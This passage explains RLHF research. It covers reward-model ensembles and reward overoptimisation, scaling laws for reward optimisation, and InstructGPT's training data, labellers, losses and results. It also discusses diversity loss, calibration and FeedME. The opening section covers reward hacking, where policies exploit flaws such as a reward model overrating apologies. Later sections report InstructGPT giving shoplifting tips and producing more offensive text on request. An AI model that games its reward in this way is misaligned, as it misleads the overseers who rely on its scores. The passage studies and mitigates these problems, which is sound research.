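The mean favours B because of one extravagant score, while the two cautious rules favour A.

Coste and colleagues also used a gold reward model, but in some tests reversed a quarter of its labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n, neither cautious rule led to any overoptimisation, while the mean did when labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as strong, which made the final policy noticeably worse.

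Five models trained on the same data can still all overrate the same response, and then even the lowest score is too high. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Work from 2026 tries to find such mistakes or adapt to them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The paper proposes giving the reward model access to the policy's internal activations so that it can adapt as the policy changes. The activations for overoptimised answers looked clearly different from those for normal ones, though the comparison used only eight of each. *IR³* (2026) divides a learned reward into a sound part and a part that the policy has exploited. It then retrains the policy on the sound part alone, subtracts the exploited part,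 or limits the exploited part with a penalty that rises whenever the policy exceeds the limit.

### How far the data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

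√min(ln M, K)

The theory treats the true rewards of possible answers as random draws from a bell curve. The best of n draws is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, so each further improvement requires many more draws. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. The KL limit restricts the gain in a similar way, because a policy that stays close to its starting point can favor the best answers only to a limited degree.

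K should therefore grow in proportion to ln M. A lower limit wastes some of the data, and a higher one risks overoptimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so the policy can move twice as far, but the possible gain rises by only about 41 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of ln M accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, and a straight line in M for only about half. For the smallest proxy, ln M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that the best gold score grows slowly with M. The experiments used best-of-n and a mathematical stand-in for reinforcement learning, with no human labellers.

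When the labels come from people, no gold score shows where the peak is, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the finished model with new human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests.

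## The three training steps that made GPT-3 follow instructions

Stiennon and colleagues had trained models only to summarise, but OpenAI's customers used GPT-3 to write adverts, answer questions, sort tweets and do much else. To train one model for all of these tasks, Ouyang and colleagues kept the procedure from the work on summaries but used more varied data. In step 1, GPT-3 learns to imitate answers written by labellers. In step 2, a reward model learns from labellers' rankings of several answers to the same prompt. In step 3, PPO trains the model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The researchers trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters this way.

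### Where the prompts came from

The researchers needed prompts that read like instructions, but people seldom sent such prompts to GPT-3, so labellers wrote the first ones. For some, labellers could choose any task, as long as the tasks varied. Others gave an instruction with several worked examples, such as tweets marked positive or negative. The rest were based on uses people had described when applying for access to GPT-3. To protect the applicants' privacy, a separate labeller first rewrote the applications as vague descriptions.

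A first model, trained only on example answers, went online in January 2021. The researchers then collected prompts from people who tried it in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for testing models. A notice told users that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The researchers did not use data from customers' finished products, because informed consent was harder to get there. They dropped prompts that began with the same long passage as another, took at most about 200 from any one customer and filtered out personal information. They also split the data by customer, so that no customer had prompts in both the training data and the final test.

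| Step | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from users | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| 2. Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| 3. PPO | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The 13,000 prompts in step 1 cover fewer than 13,000 separate tasks. If a labeller wrote one instruction with five worked examples, the researchers could make five training prompts from it, each using a different example as the question and the other four as context.

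Of the users' prompts in step 2, 46 per cent were requests to generate text such as a story or an advert, 12 per cent were general questions, 11 per cent were requests for ideas and 8 per cent were chats. Most of the rest were requests to rewrite, summarise, classify, extract facts or answer questions about a supplied text. More than 96 per cent of the data was in English.

A team that wants to repeat this has to decide how much to rely on prompts written by labellers. Labellers can write prompts before any product exists, and can be told to cover rare tasks. Users' prompts show what people want, but collecting them requires a working model, consent and privacy checks. Public collections of language tasks are a third, inexpensive source, but they tend to contain tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. Those two kinds of task made up only about 18 per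 cent of what OpenAI's users asked for.

### Forty contractors and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a screening test with three scored parts: flagging sensitive text, ranking answers by quality and writing replies to sensitive prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75 per cent agreement with their own judgements on the first two parts and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. They also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about, and chose a team that covered a broad range.

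The researchers kept the team of labellers small so that they could talk to its members, and answered questions in a shared chat room. Labellers had to work out what the writer of a prompt wanted and skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear. Even so, two labellers agreed on which answer was better only about 73 per cent of the time. To save money, the researchers usually had one person label each comparison, which let them cover more prompts but left no record of where labellers would have disagreed.

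Labellers had instructions to aim for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, but the order of priority changed during the project. When producing training data, they put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues say were what they really cared about. A much more helpful answer could still rank higher if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as medical advice. In borderline cases, labellers were to choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

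The researchers put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness in training because the reverse would have meant deciding when the model should refuse, and the acceptable risk differs between applications. A model might also learn to refuse innocent requests. As a result, the reward model learned to favour helpful answers even when they could do harm. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the finished model offered several suggestions.

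### Step 1: imitating example answers

One labeller's prompt defined "serendipity" and asked for a sentence containing the word. GPT-3 responded with three more definitions, each followed by the same request. The labeller answered with one sentence about running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in that sentence, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

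Most example answers were short. The median length was 18 tokens for answers to labellers' own prompts and 39 tokens for answers to users' prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues trained the supervised model for 16 passes through the data, although its loss on example answers it had not seen began to rise after one pass, the usual sign of overfitting. More passes still improved both its reward model scores and its ratings from people. The loss was a poor guide to quality because an answer can be good without matching the labeller's wording. They therefore picked the final version by its reward model score, so a team using this method needs a reward model before it can choose its final supervised model.

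The researchers used these 16-pass models mainly for comparison. The models that went on to step 3 had only two passes through the example answers, with 10 per cent of GPT-3's original training text mixed in. They also tried one pass, and mixing in either none of the original text or 50 per cent. The 10 per cent mix did best, though the choice made little difference after PPO.

### Step 2: learning from rankings

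For each prompt, labellers saw between four and nine answers, mostly from supervised models and some from models already trained with PPO. They scored each answer's quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content. Then they ranked all the answers, with ties allowed. The researchers trained the reward model only on the rankings and dropped the ties.

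A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, because each answer can be paired with K − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so 33,207 prompts give between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties are removed.

These pairs overlap. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already implies that A beats C. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries about 18 bits of information, half of what 36 independent choices would carry. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the same answer came up in as many as eight separate gradient steps, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They therefore used all the pairs from one prompt in the same step:

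loss = −average over pairs of ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer the labeller preferred, y₂ is the other answer and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Averaging over each prompt's pairs gives a prompt with 36 pairs the same weight as one with 6.

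Suppose a labeller ranks four answers to the serendipity prompt in the order A, B, C, D. A is a good sentence, B is a good sentence after a needless definition, C misuses the word and D repeats the request. The reward model currently scores them 1.0, 0.5, 0.8 and −1.0:

| Labeller's preference | Difference in score | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
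| A over C | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| A over D | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| B over C | −0.3 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| B over D | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| C over D | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

The average loss is 0.40. The largest loss comes from B and C, which the model ranks in the wrong order. One gradient step on all six pairs raises B's score and lowers C's. Training on the pairs together also saves computation. With nine answers, the model processes each one once, instead of processing two for each of 36 pairs.

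Longer rankings produce more pairs for each prompt a labeller reads, but other teams have preferred simpler questions. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes more than a million comparisons of two answers each, a format Meta chose to cover as many different prompts as possible. According to the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic's team in 2022 left out ties and weak preferences and gave all the remaining comparisons equal weight. This removes judgments that may be little better than guesses, but also the information that two answers are about equally good.

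Ouyang and colleagues used one reward model, with 6 billion parameters, for policies of every size. A model with 175 billion parameters might have predicted labellers' choices better, but its training was less stable. This was a particular concern because the value function, the network that estimates the final score during PPO, started as a copy of the reward model. Using 175 billion parameters for both networks would also have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In early tests, the 6-billion-parameter reward model produced equally strong policies. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), on Alibaba's language models, instead describes a reward model that started from a pretrained model of the same size as the policy.

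### Step 3: optimising without forgetting

Before PPO, the researchers shifted the reward model's scores so that the labellers' example answers averaged zero. They then trained the policy to maximise

average of [r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))] + γ × average of ln π(z)

The first average covers the policy's answers, y, to users' prompts, x. As before, π is the policy and ρ is the supervised model it started from. The second average covers passages, z, from GPT-3's training text. The researchers set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8.

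The reward, r, trains the policy to do more than imitate, and the KL penalty, the term with β, limits overoptimisation. Step 3 used only users' prompts, so suppose a user sends a request like the one about serendipity. The policy writes a sensible sentence that scores 0.9 and is 20 times as likely as under the supervised model. The penalty is 0.02 × ln 20 = 0.06, which leaves 0.84. Another answer has 50 tokens and scores 1.4 because it contains a phrase that the reward model overrates. If each token is e (about 2.7) times as likely as under the supervised model, the logarithm for the whole answer is 50 and the penalty is 1.0, which leaves 0.4, less than for the sensible sentence. In tests with different values of β, human ratings were best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

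The last term keeps training the policy to predict its original kind of text during PPO, which protects abilities that the users' prompts rarely exercise. Without this term, PPO made the models worse on several public tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". On SQuADv2, which asks questions about a paragraph, the largest model's score without worked examples fell from 64 to 44 out of 100. Adding the term brought the score back to 60. The researchers call this version PPO-ptx, and they use the name InstructGPT to refer to it.

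A stronger KL penalty did not do the same job, although *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that a model's KL divergence from its base model, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much it forgets. When Ouyang and colleagues raised β a hundredfold on their smallest model, it still did not fully recover on SQuADv2 or on DROP, another reading test, and its reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to users' prompts, so it does not directly limit changes in how the model handles other text. *RL's Razor* also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but InstructGPT did not fit this pattern on SQuADv2, where the largest supervised model scored 58 and the largest model trained with PPO alone scored 44.

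The researchers mixed in eight pretraining passages for every answer the policy wrote, which doubled the training time. With four, the policy often got steadily worse at predicting pretraining text. Early results suggested that using 32 improved human ratings, but training took several times as long. The pretraining text can also reinforce undesirable behavior, since GPT-3's training data included toxic writing. Ouyang and colleagues suggested filtering out the toxic writing, which they had not done.

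A team that starts from somebody else's model may not have the text it was trained on. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) adds a similar term to the fine-tuning loss and finds that passages generated by the model itself can replace the real pretraining data. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that replay, which brings earlier material back into training, also reduces lasting forgetting when models learn mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning.

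The policy generated about 256,000 answers in total, roughly eight per prompt, in some 500 batches of 512. Training used each batch once, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had made four passes. Longer training did not help the smallest model.

The finished model answered the original serendipity prompt by restating the definition and then describing how Lori found a job she loved after moving to a new city. It followed the instruction but used 55 words, compared with the labeller's 14.

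A team can then repeat steps 2 and 3 with rankings of the new policy's answers. Ouyang and colleagues did little of this, and most of their comparisons came from supervised models. Meta collected new comparisons before each round of training Llama 2-Chat. Collecting new comparisons requires more labelling, but it addresses the problem that produced the endless Pong rallies.

### The computing bill

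Ouyang and colleagues measure training computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs a million billion operations a second for a day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 of these. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and PPO with the pretraining mix took 60, together about 1.8 per cent of GPT-3's total. These figures exclude the reward model, failed experiments and labellers' pay, though the researchers write that data collection and experimental runs also cost only a fraction of what was spent on training GPT-3.

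OpenAI concluded that the procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, reasoning that so little additional training could not teach it much new. The small amount of training alone does not prove this, but the conclusion fits the earlier finding that GPT-3 could do many tasks once a prompt contained worked examples. The versions that OpenAI offered to customers in January 2022 learned from the same human feedback, but through a slightly different training method from the published one.

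## What the training changed in the model's behaviour

A language model can follow an instruction and still give a poor answer, or give an appealing answer that ignores part of the instruction. In an example from Ouyang and colleagues, a labeller's prompt supplied a news passage about the job market and asked for two bullet points, one on a positive trend and one on a negative one. GPT-3 continued the article with unemployment figures of its own. InstructGPT wrote two bullet points in the requested format, but the first suggested that recent job gains had been larger than in earlier months, although according to the passage they had slowed.

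Labellers chose which of the whole answers they preferred. They also answered yes-or-no questions about each answer, such as whether it attempted the right task and kept to explicit limits like "two paragraphs or less". InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on both questions. It had more trouble when a prompt combined several conditions, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It could also miss an unstated condition. For example, when a user asked in Swedish for a story about a frog, it wrote the story mostly in English.

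### What labellers preferred

The table shows how often, on customers' test prompts, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to other models of the same size:

| Compared with | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on labellers' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks | 78% |
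| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, another such collection | 79% |

Labellers even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, whether or not GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The smaller model can't have contained more knowledge than the larger one, so for these users' requests, how a model used its knowledge mattered more than how much it had.

To make the comparison with GPT-3 fair, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best text to put in front of a user's request. They used the text that the reward model scored highest. A longer search might have narrowed the gap further.

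Two features of the test could have favoured InstructGPT. First, most of the prompts had been written for earlier InstructGPT models, so the researchers also tried prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results were similar. Second, the judges had also supplied the training data, so the researchers hired other labellers through the same companies, without a screening test. These labellers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The researchers also trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of the original labellers. The models predicted 72.4 per cent of those labellers' choices and 69.6 per cent of the remaining labellers' choices. The training had evidently captured more than individual labellers' tastes, though all the labellers came from the same pool of contractors.

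### Invented facts, toxicity and bias

OpenAI published further results with its announcement of InstructGPT:

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented facts | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| Answers suitable for a customer assistant | 81% | 88% | 90% |
| Score on TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

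The first row covers tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt. The paper gives 21 per cent for InstructGPT instead of 17. On either figure, InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 but at least twice as often as the supervised model. Imitating labellers' answers had therefore produced the whole improvement, and the reinforcement step undid part of it. One possible reason is that labellers' example answers were short, and a model that writes short answers has less room to invent anything.

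TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that can lead a model to repeat common misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues report in their introduction that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. In their results section, which relies on human ratings, they call the gains "small but significant". Two colleagues thanked in the acknowledgements had pointed out that the automatic scores exaggerated the gains, so the smaller claim is safer. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

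To test toxicity, the researchers had models complete sentences, many with offensive openings, and scored the results with an automatic service. When the prompt asked for a polite and respectful completion, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, its advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive language, the largest InstructGPT model's average toxicity score was 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. Most of the change in toxicity thus came from the model following instructions more closely, including instructions to be offensive.

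The tests of bias used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". They measured entropy, which is 1 bit when a model finds both sentences equally likely and 0.72 bits when it splits its probability 80 to 20. Lower entropy counts as more bias. On one set of pairs, the largest GPT-3 and InstructGPT models had almost the same scores, 0.735 and 0.737. When the prompt asked for respect, InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 (0.70 against 0.80). But entropy falls whenever a model becomes more certain, whichever sentence it favours, and Ouyang and colleagues saw no clear tendency towards stereotypes. The tests give no sign that the training reduced bias, but they don't show that it made stereotyping worse.

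The training also left or created some odd behaviours. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. The researchers suspected that this came from a lack of training prompts with false premises. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. This probably came from the labelling instructions, which encouraged labellers to reward humility about what is known.

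### The alignment tax

Mixing GPT-3's original training text into PPO reduced the alignment tax, but how much of this loss of ability remained depends on how one tests the model. These are the scores of the largest models with worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a paragraph) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
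| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

With examples in the prompt, InstructGPT fully recovered on SQuADv2, beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag and lost two or three points on the other benchmarks. Without examples, it lost much more on DROP, scoring 15.2 to GPT-3's 27.5. The supervised model scored only 15.8, so reinforcement learning was not the main cause of this loss.

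The supervised model did as well as GPT-3 on DROP when given examples, so it could still do the task. Without examples, it may have answered in a different form. The score counts how many words an answer shares with a reference answer of a few words, so a correct answer in a full sentence loses points. Part of the drop in scores on reading tests may therefore reflect a change in style. That explanation works less well for PPO alone, which did much worse than GPT-3 on three of the four tests even when examples showed the expected format.

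### How much the reinforcement step added

Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised model 73.4 per cent of the time, which is the most direct measure of what steps 2 and 3 added. The Bradley-Terry formula converts preference rates into differences in score, so it can give a rough estimate of these steps' share of the total improvement over GPT-3. The 85 per cent preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 corresponds to a difference of 1.73, and the 73.4 per cent preference to a difference of 1.01. By this estimate, reinforcement learning would account for a little under 60 per cent of the improvement and supervised fine-tuning for the rest.

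This division is approximate. Labellers also compared the FLAN model with the supervised model, and preferred the FLAN model's answers 30 per cent of the time. From these results, the formula predicts that they would prefer InstructGPT to the FLAN model 87 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was 78 per cent.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because InstructGPT learned from more human judgements on more realistic requests. Its reward model was trained on more prompts than the supervised model was, and most of them came from users. A supervised model trained on as many answers to users' prompts might have come closer to InstructGPT, although labellers would have taken longer to write answers than to rank them.

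In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues tested how well supervised training and RLHF carry over to unfamiliar tasks. They used 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's language model LLaMA. They tested models trained to summarise Reddit posts on news articles as well, and gave models trained to follow instructions requests from other collections, including instructions with several dependent steps. GPT-4 judged the answers. Models trained with RLHF did better than supervised ones on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and their advantage was greatest where the test differed most from the training data.

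A likely reason is that a supervised model is trained only on good answers to its training prompts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and learns which of its mistakes lower the score, so it is also trained on situations the example answers don't cover. GPT-4 is an imperfect substitute for human judges, but Kirk and colleagues compared its choices with people's and considered it a good substitute.

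### A thousand examples, or three

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with users. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant.

They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The researchers wrote 200 themselves in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant, and took the last 50 from a public collection of tasks. People then compared the answers of the resulting model, LIMA, with those of other models on 300 prompts:

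| Compared with | LIMA's answer preferred or about as good |
|---|---|
| DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

The choice of examples mattered more than their number. In tests with a smaller model, training on answers filtered for quality raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale compared with training on unfiltered ones. Adding more examples of the same kind helped little.

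LIMA is strong evidence that a few good examples can turn a base model into a capable assistant. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because LIMA and DaVinci003 started from different base models, and Zhou and colleagues did not train their own model with human feedback for comparison. The table also counts ties in LIMA's favour, and people strictly preferred GPT-4 in 57 per cent of cases. Thirteen examples of how to deal with harmful requests were too few, as LIMA responded safely to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent.

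Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, went further and left the base model's parameters unchanged. They first compared Llama 2 with its chat version, which Meta had trained with human feedback. The chat model answered 1,000 prompts. For each token in its answers, the researchers gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7 per cent of the time and in its top three 92.2 per cent. The tokens that differed most were words of style and caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and they clustered near the start of an answer.

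These percentages understate how much the training changed the model's behaviour, because a few different tokens can determine what the rest of an answer is about. At every step, the base model was continuing an answer that the chat model had begun. If the chat model opens with "sorry", the base model will also predict a refusal, although on its own it might have complied.

Lin and colleagues then wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, called URIAL, with a description of a good assistant and three example conversations. GPT-4 rated the answers for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated them for safety. The average scores, out of 5, were:

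| Base model | Request in a simple template | With URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (human feedback) |
| Mistral, 7 billion | not tested | 4.63 | 4.44 (supervised only) |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (human feedback) |

For the better base models, three examples did as well as fine-tuning. This seems to conflict with Ouyang and colleagues' result, in which GPT-3 with examples clearly lost to InstructGPT. Different base models and judges may explain part of the difference. The style of the examples also matters. When Lin and colleagues used plainly written ones with the smaller Llama model, it scored only 3.18.

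Lin and colleagues modelled the successful examples on ChatGPT's lists, friendly openings and closing summaries, and suggested that the lists came from training on human feedback. The prompt shows that a base model can adopt such a style without further training, but the style it copied was one that earlier preference training had found users like. Lin and colleagues don't recommend URIAL as a general replacement for fine-tuning, and expect that coding, mathematics and agentic tasks may still need it.

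### More of the same answer

But Kirk and colleagues also found that models trained with RLHF gave much less varied answers than supervised models. They drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured how much the answers differed in wording, meaning and logic. On some measures, even the RLHF models' answers to different prompts were more alike.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows why this can happen. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β). Suppose two jokes start out equally likely, and the reward model scores the first 0.1 higher, a difference readers would be unlikely to notice. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the best policy would produce the first joke e^5, or about 148, times as often as the second. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

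The labellers may add to the effect. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that people tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. They call this typicality bias. If it adds α ln ρ to the reward of an answer with starting probability ρ, the best policy raises every starting probability to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely, and when α is four times β, it becomes 32 times as likely. Collecting more labels wouldn't help, because a reward model that predicted the labellers' preferences perfectly would reproduce the bias.

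Reinforcement learning isn't the only cause, though. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety at each stage of training for Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released the intermediate versions. One line, Think, learned from the written-out reasoning of two other models, and another, Instruct, from a broader mix of sources. The preference stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The final stage rewarded answers that a program could check. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning was left, on average over 15 tasks:

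| Line of models | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | 93% |

Imitating two teachers removed more variety than the preference stage did in either line. Preference training removed 23 points in the Instruct line, which had more variety left to lose. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers removed little when applied directly to the base model. So the loss depends heavily on the training data and the kind of reward, and Kirk and colleagues' finding doesn't hold for every form of reinforcement learning. These models learned from comparisons made partly by GPT models, so the experiment doesn't directly test training on people's choices. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that supervised fine-tuning can leave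 a model more varied than the text it imitates.

Some loss of variety is welcome, because training removes wrong answers, which differ from one another. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83 per cent of the loss remained on a test of following explicit instructions, so the correct answers had themselves become more alike. On a coding test, only 38 per cent remained. The trade-off between quality and variety was clearest in story writing. An automatic judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time, but 16 stories from the same prompt contained the equivalent of 2.6 distinct ones, down from 6.9.

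Models from different companies may also give similar answers. The best-known evidence is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. It reported that the answers formed two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver, and warned of a long-term risk to human creativity.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers and weavers in 13.6 per cent, behind sculptors and pickpockets. In a set of answers shared by the original researchers, rivers reached 90 per cent and weaving only 3 per cent. The answers in both sets are strikingly similar, but they include many rare alternatives alongside the one favourite. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

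Their main objection is that *Artificial Hivemind* used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, although any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format. The paper treated two answers as near-copies if their similarity score exceeded 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs with clearly different ideas also exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains. Neither study asked people to write metaphors for comparison, and people might well mention rivers too.

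Users can still get the rarer answers by asking for them. Verbalized Sampling, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, has the model list several answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked no better than asking for many answers at once. The benefit may therefore come from the list, since a model with its first joke already in context can avoid repeating it. Schaeffer and colleagues also got more varied answers by changing the prompt.

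Karouzos and colleagues conclude that such changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone. However, they tested switching off the model's written reasoning, not asking the model for variety.

### Confidence after training

A model is **calibrated** if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 60 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 60 per cent should be correct. Pretraining encourages calibration because confident wrong predictions of the next token incur a high loss. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, notes that base models are often well calibrated and that training with human feedback can spoil their calibration. In the best-known case, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely before this training and much less closely afterwards.

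The same formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 60 per cent and answer B 40 per cent, and these match how often each is correct. The reward model can't identify the correct answer either, but it scores A half a point higher because A is more conventional. With β = 0.25, the odds in favour of A rise by a factor of e^2, or 7.4, and its probability becomes 92 per cent, though A is still correct only 60 per cent of the time. A was already the model's first choice, so a test that counts correct answers would show no difference. But someone who uses the probabilities to decide which answers to check would now trust A far too much.

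### Were the abilities already there?

OpenAI's view that the training mostly "unlocks" existing abilities can be tested by giving the base model several attempts at each problem. Karouzos and colleagues did this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On a single attempt, the Olmo base model solved 56 per cent of the problems and the finished Think model 93 per cent. With 16 attempts at each problem, every model they tested solved 94 to 97 per cent of them at least once. On this test, training made the model more reliable but hardly extended the range of problems it could solve.

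InstructGPT's behaviour outside its training data fits this account. Nearly all of that data was in English and little of it concerned code, yet the model could often follow instructions in French and answer questions about programs. It can't have learned French or programming from so few examples. It probably learned to treat a prompt as a request and applied this to knowledge it already had.

The results on RTE, a test of whether a passage supports a conclusion, fit less well. With the same 15 worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored 61 per cent and InstructGPT 77. The training may have taught the model something, or the examples may not have been enough to bring out what GPT-3 could already do. Chance may also have played a part, since the test has only 277 questions and a much smaller GPT-3 scored 68. It is hard to prove that training created an ability, because a better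 prompt could always show that the model had it before.

The evidence supports the claim best for knowledge and fairly easy problems. It is weaker for long or difficult tasks, where a base model may not succeed in any practical number of attempts. Even on GSM8K, the base model's 16 attempts help only a user who can tell which one is right.

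## From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

The InstructGPT models that OpenAI gave its customers in January 2022 differed slightly from the published ones. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI called the customer models' training method "similar but slightly different" and promised a publication about it.

Many readers missed that OpenAI had not used PPO to train one of these models, text-davinci-002. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the blogger Janus admits to having spent months blaming RLHF for the model's tendency to fall back on the same few answers, and nobody had objected.

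### Imitating only the best answers

Commenters on Janus's post explained the method using an index of models that OpenAI had just published for researchers. The method, which OpenAI called FeedME, is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on models' answers that labellers had scored 7 out of 7. By the same account, OpenAI used PPO and a reward model to train text-davinci-003, which it released a few days before ChatGPT.

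Suppose labellers score ten answers to a prompt and give two of them a 7, five a 5 and three a 2. FeedME trains the model to imitate the two best answers and discards the rest, so the model never learns that the fives were better than the twos. A reward model can learn from all ten. PPO then uses the reward model to score new answers from the current policy, whereas FeedME's examples stay the same throughout training.

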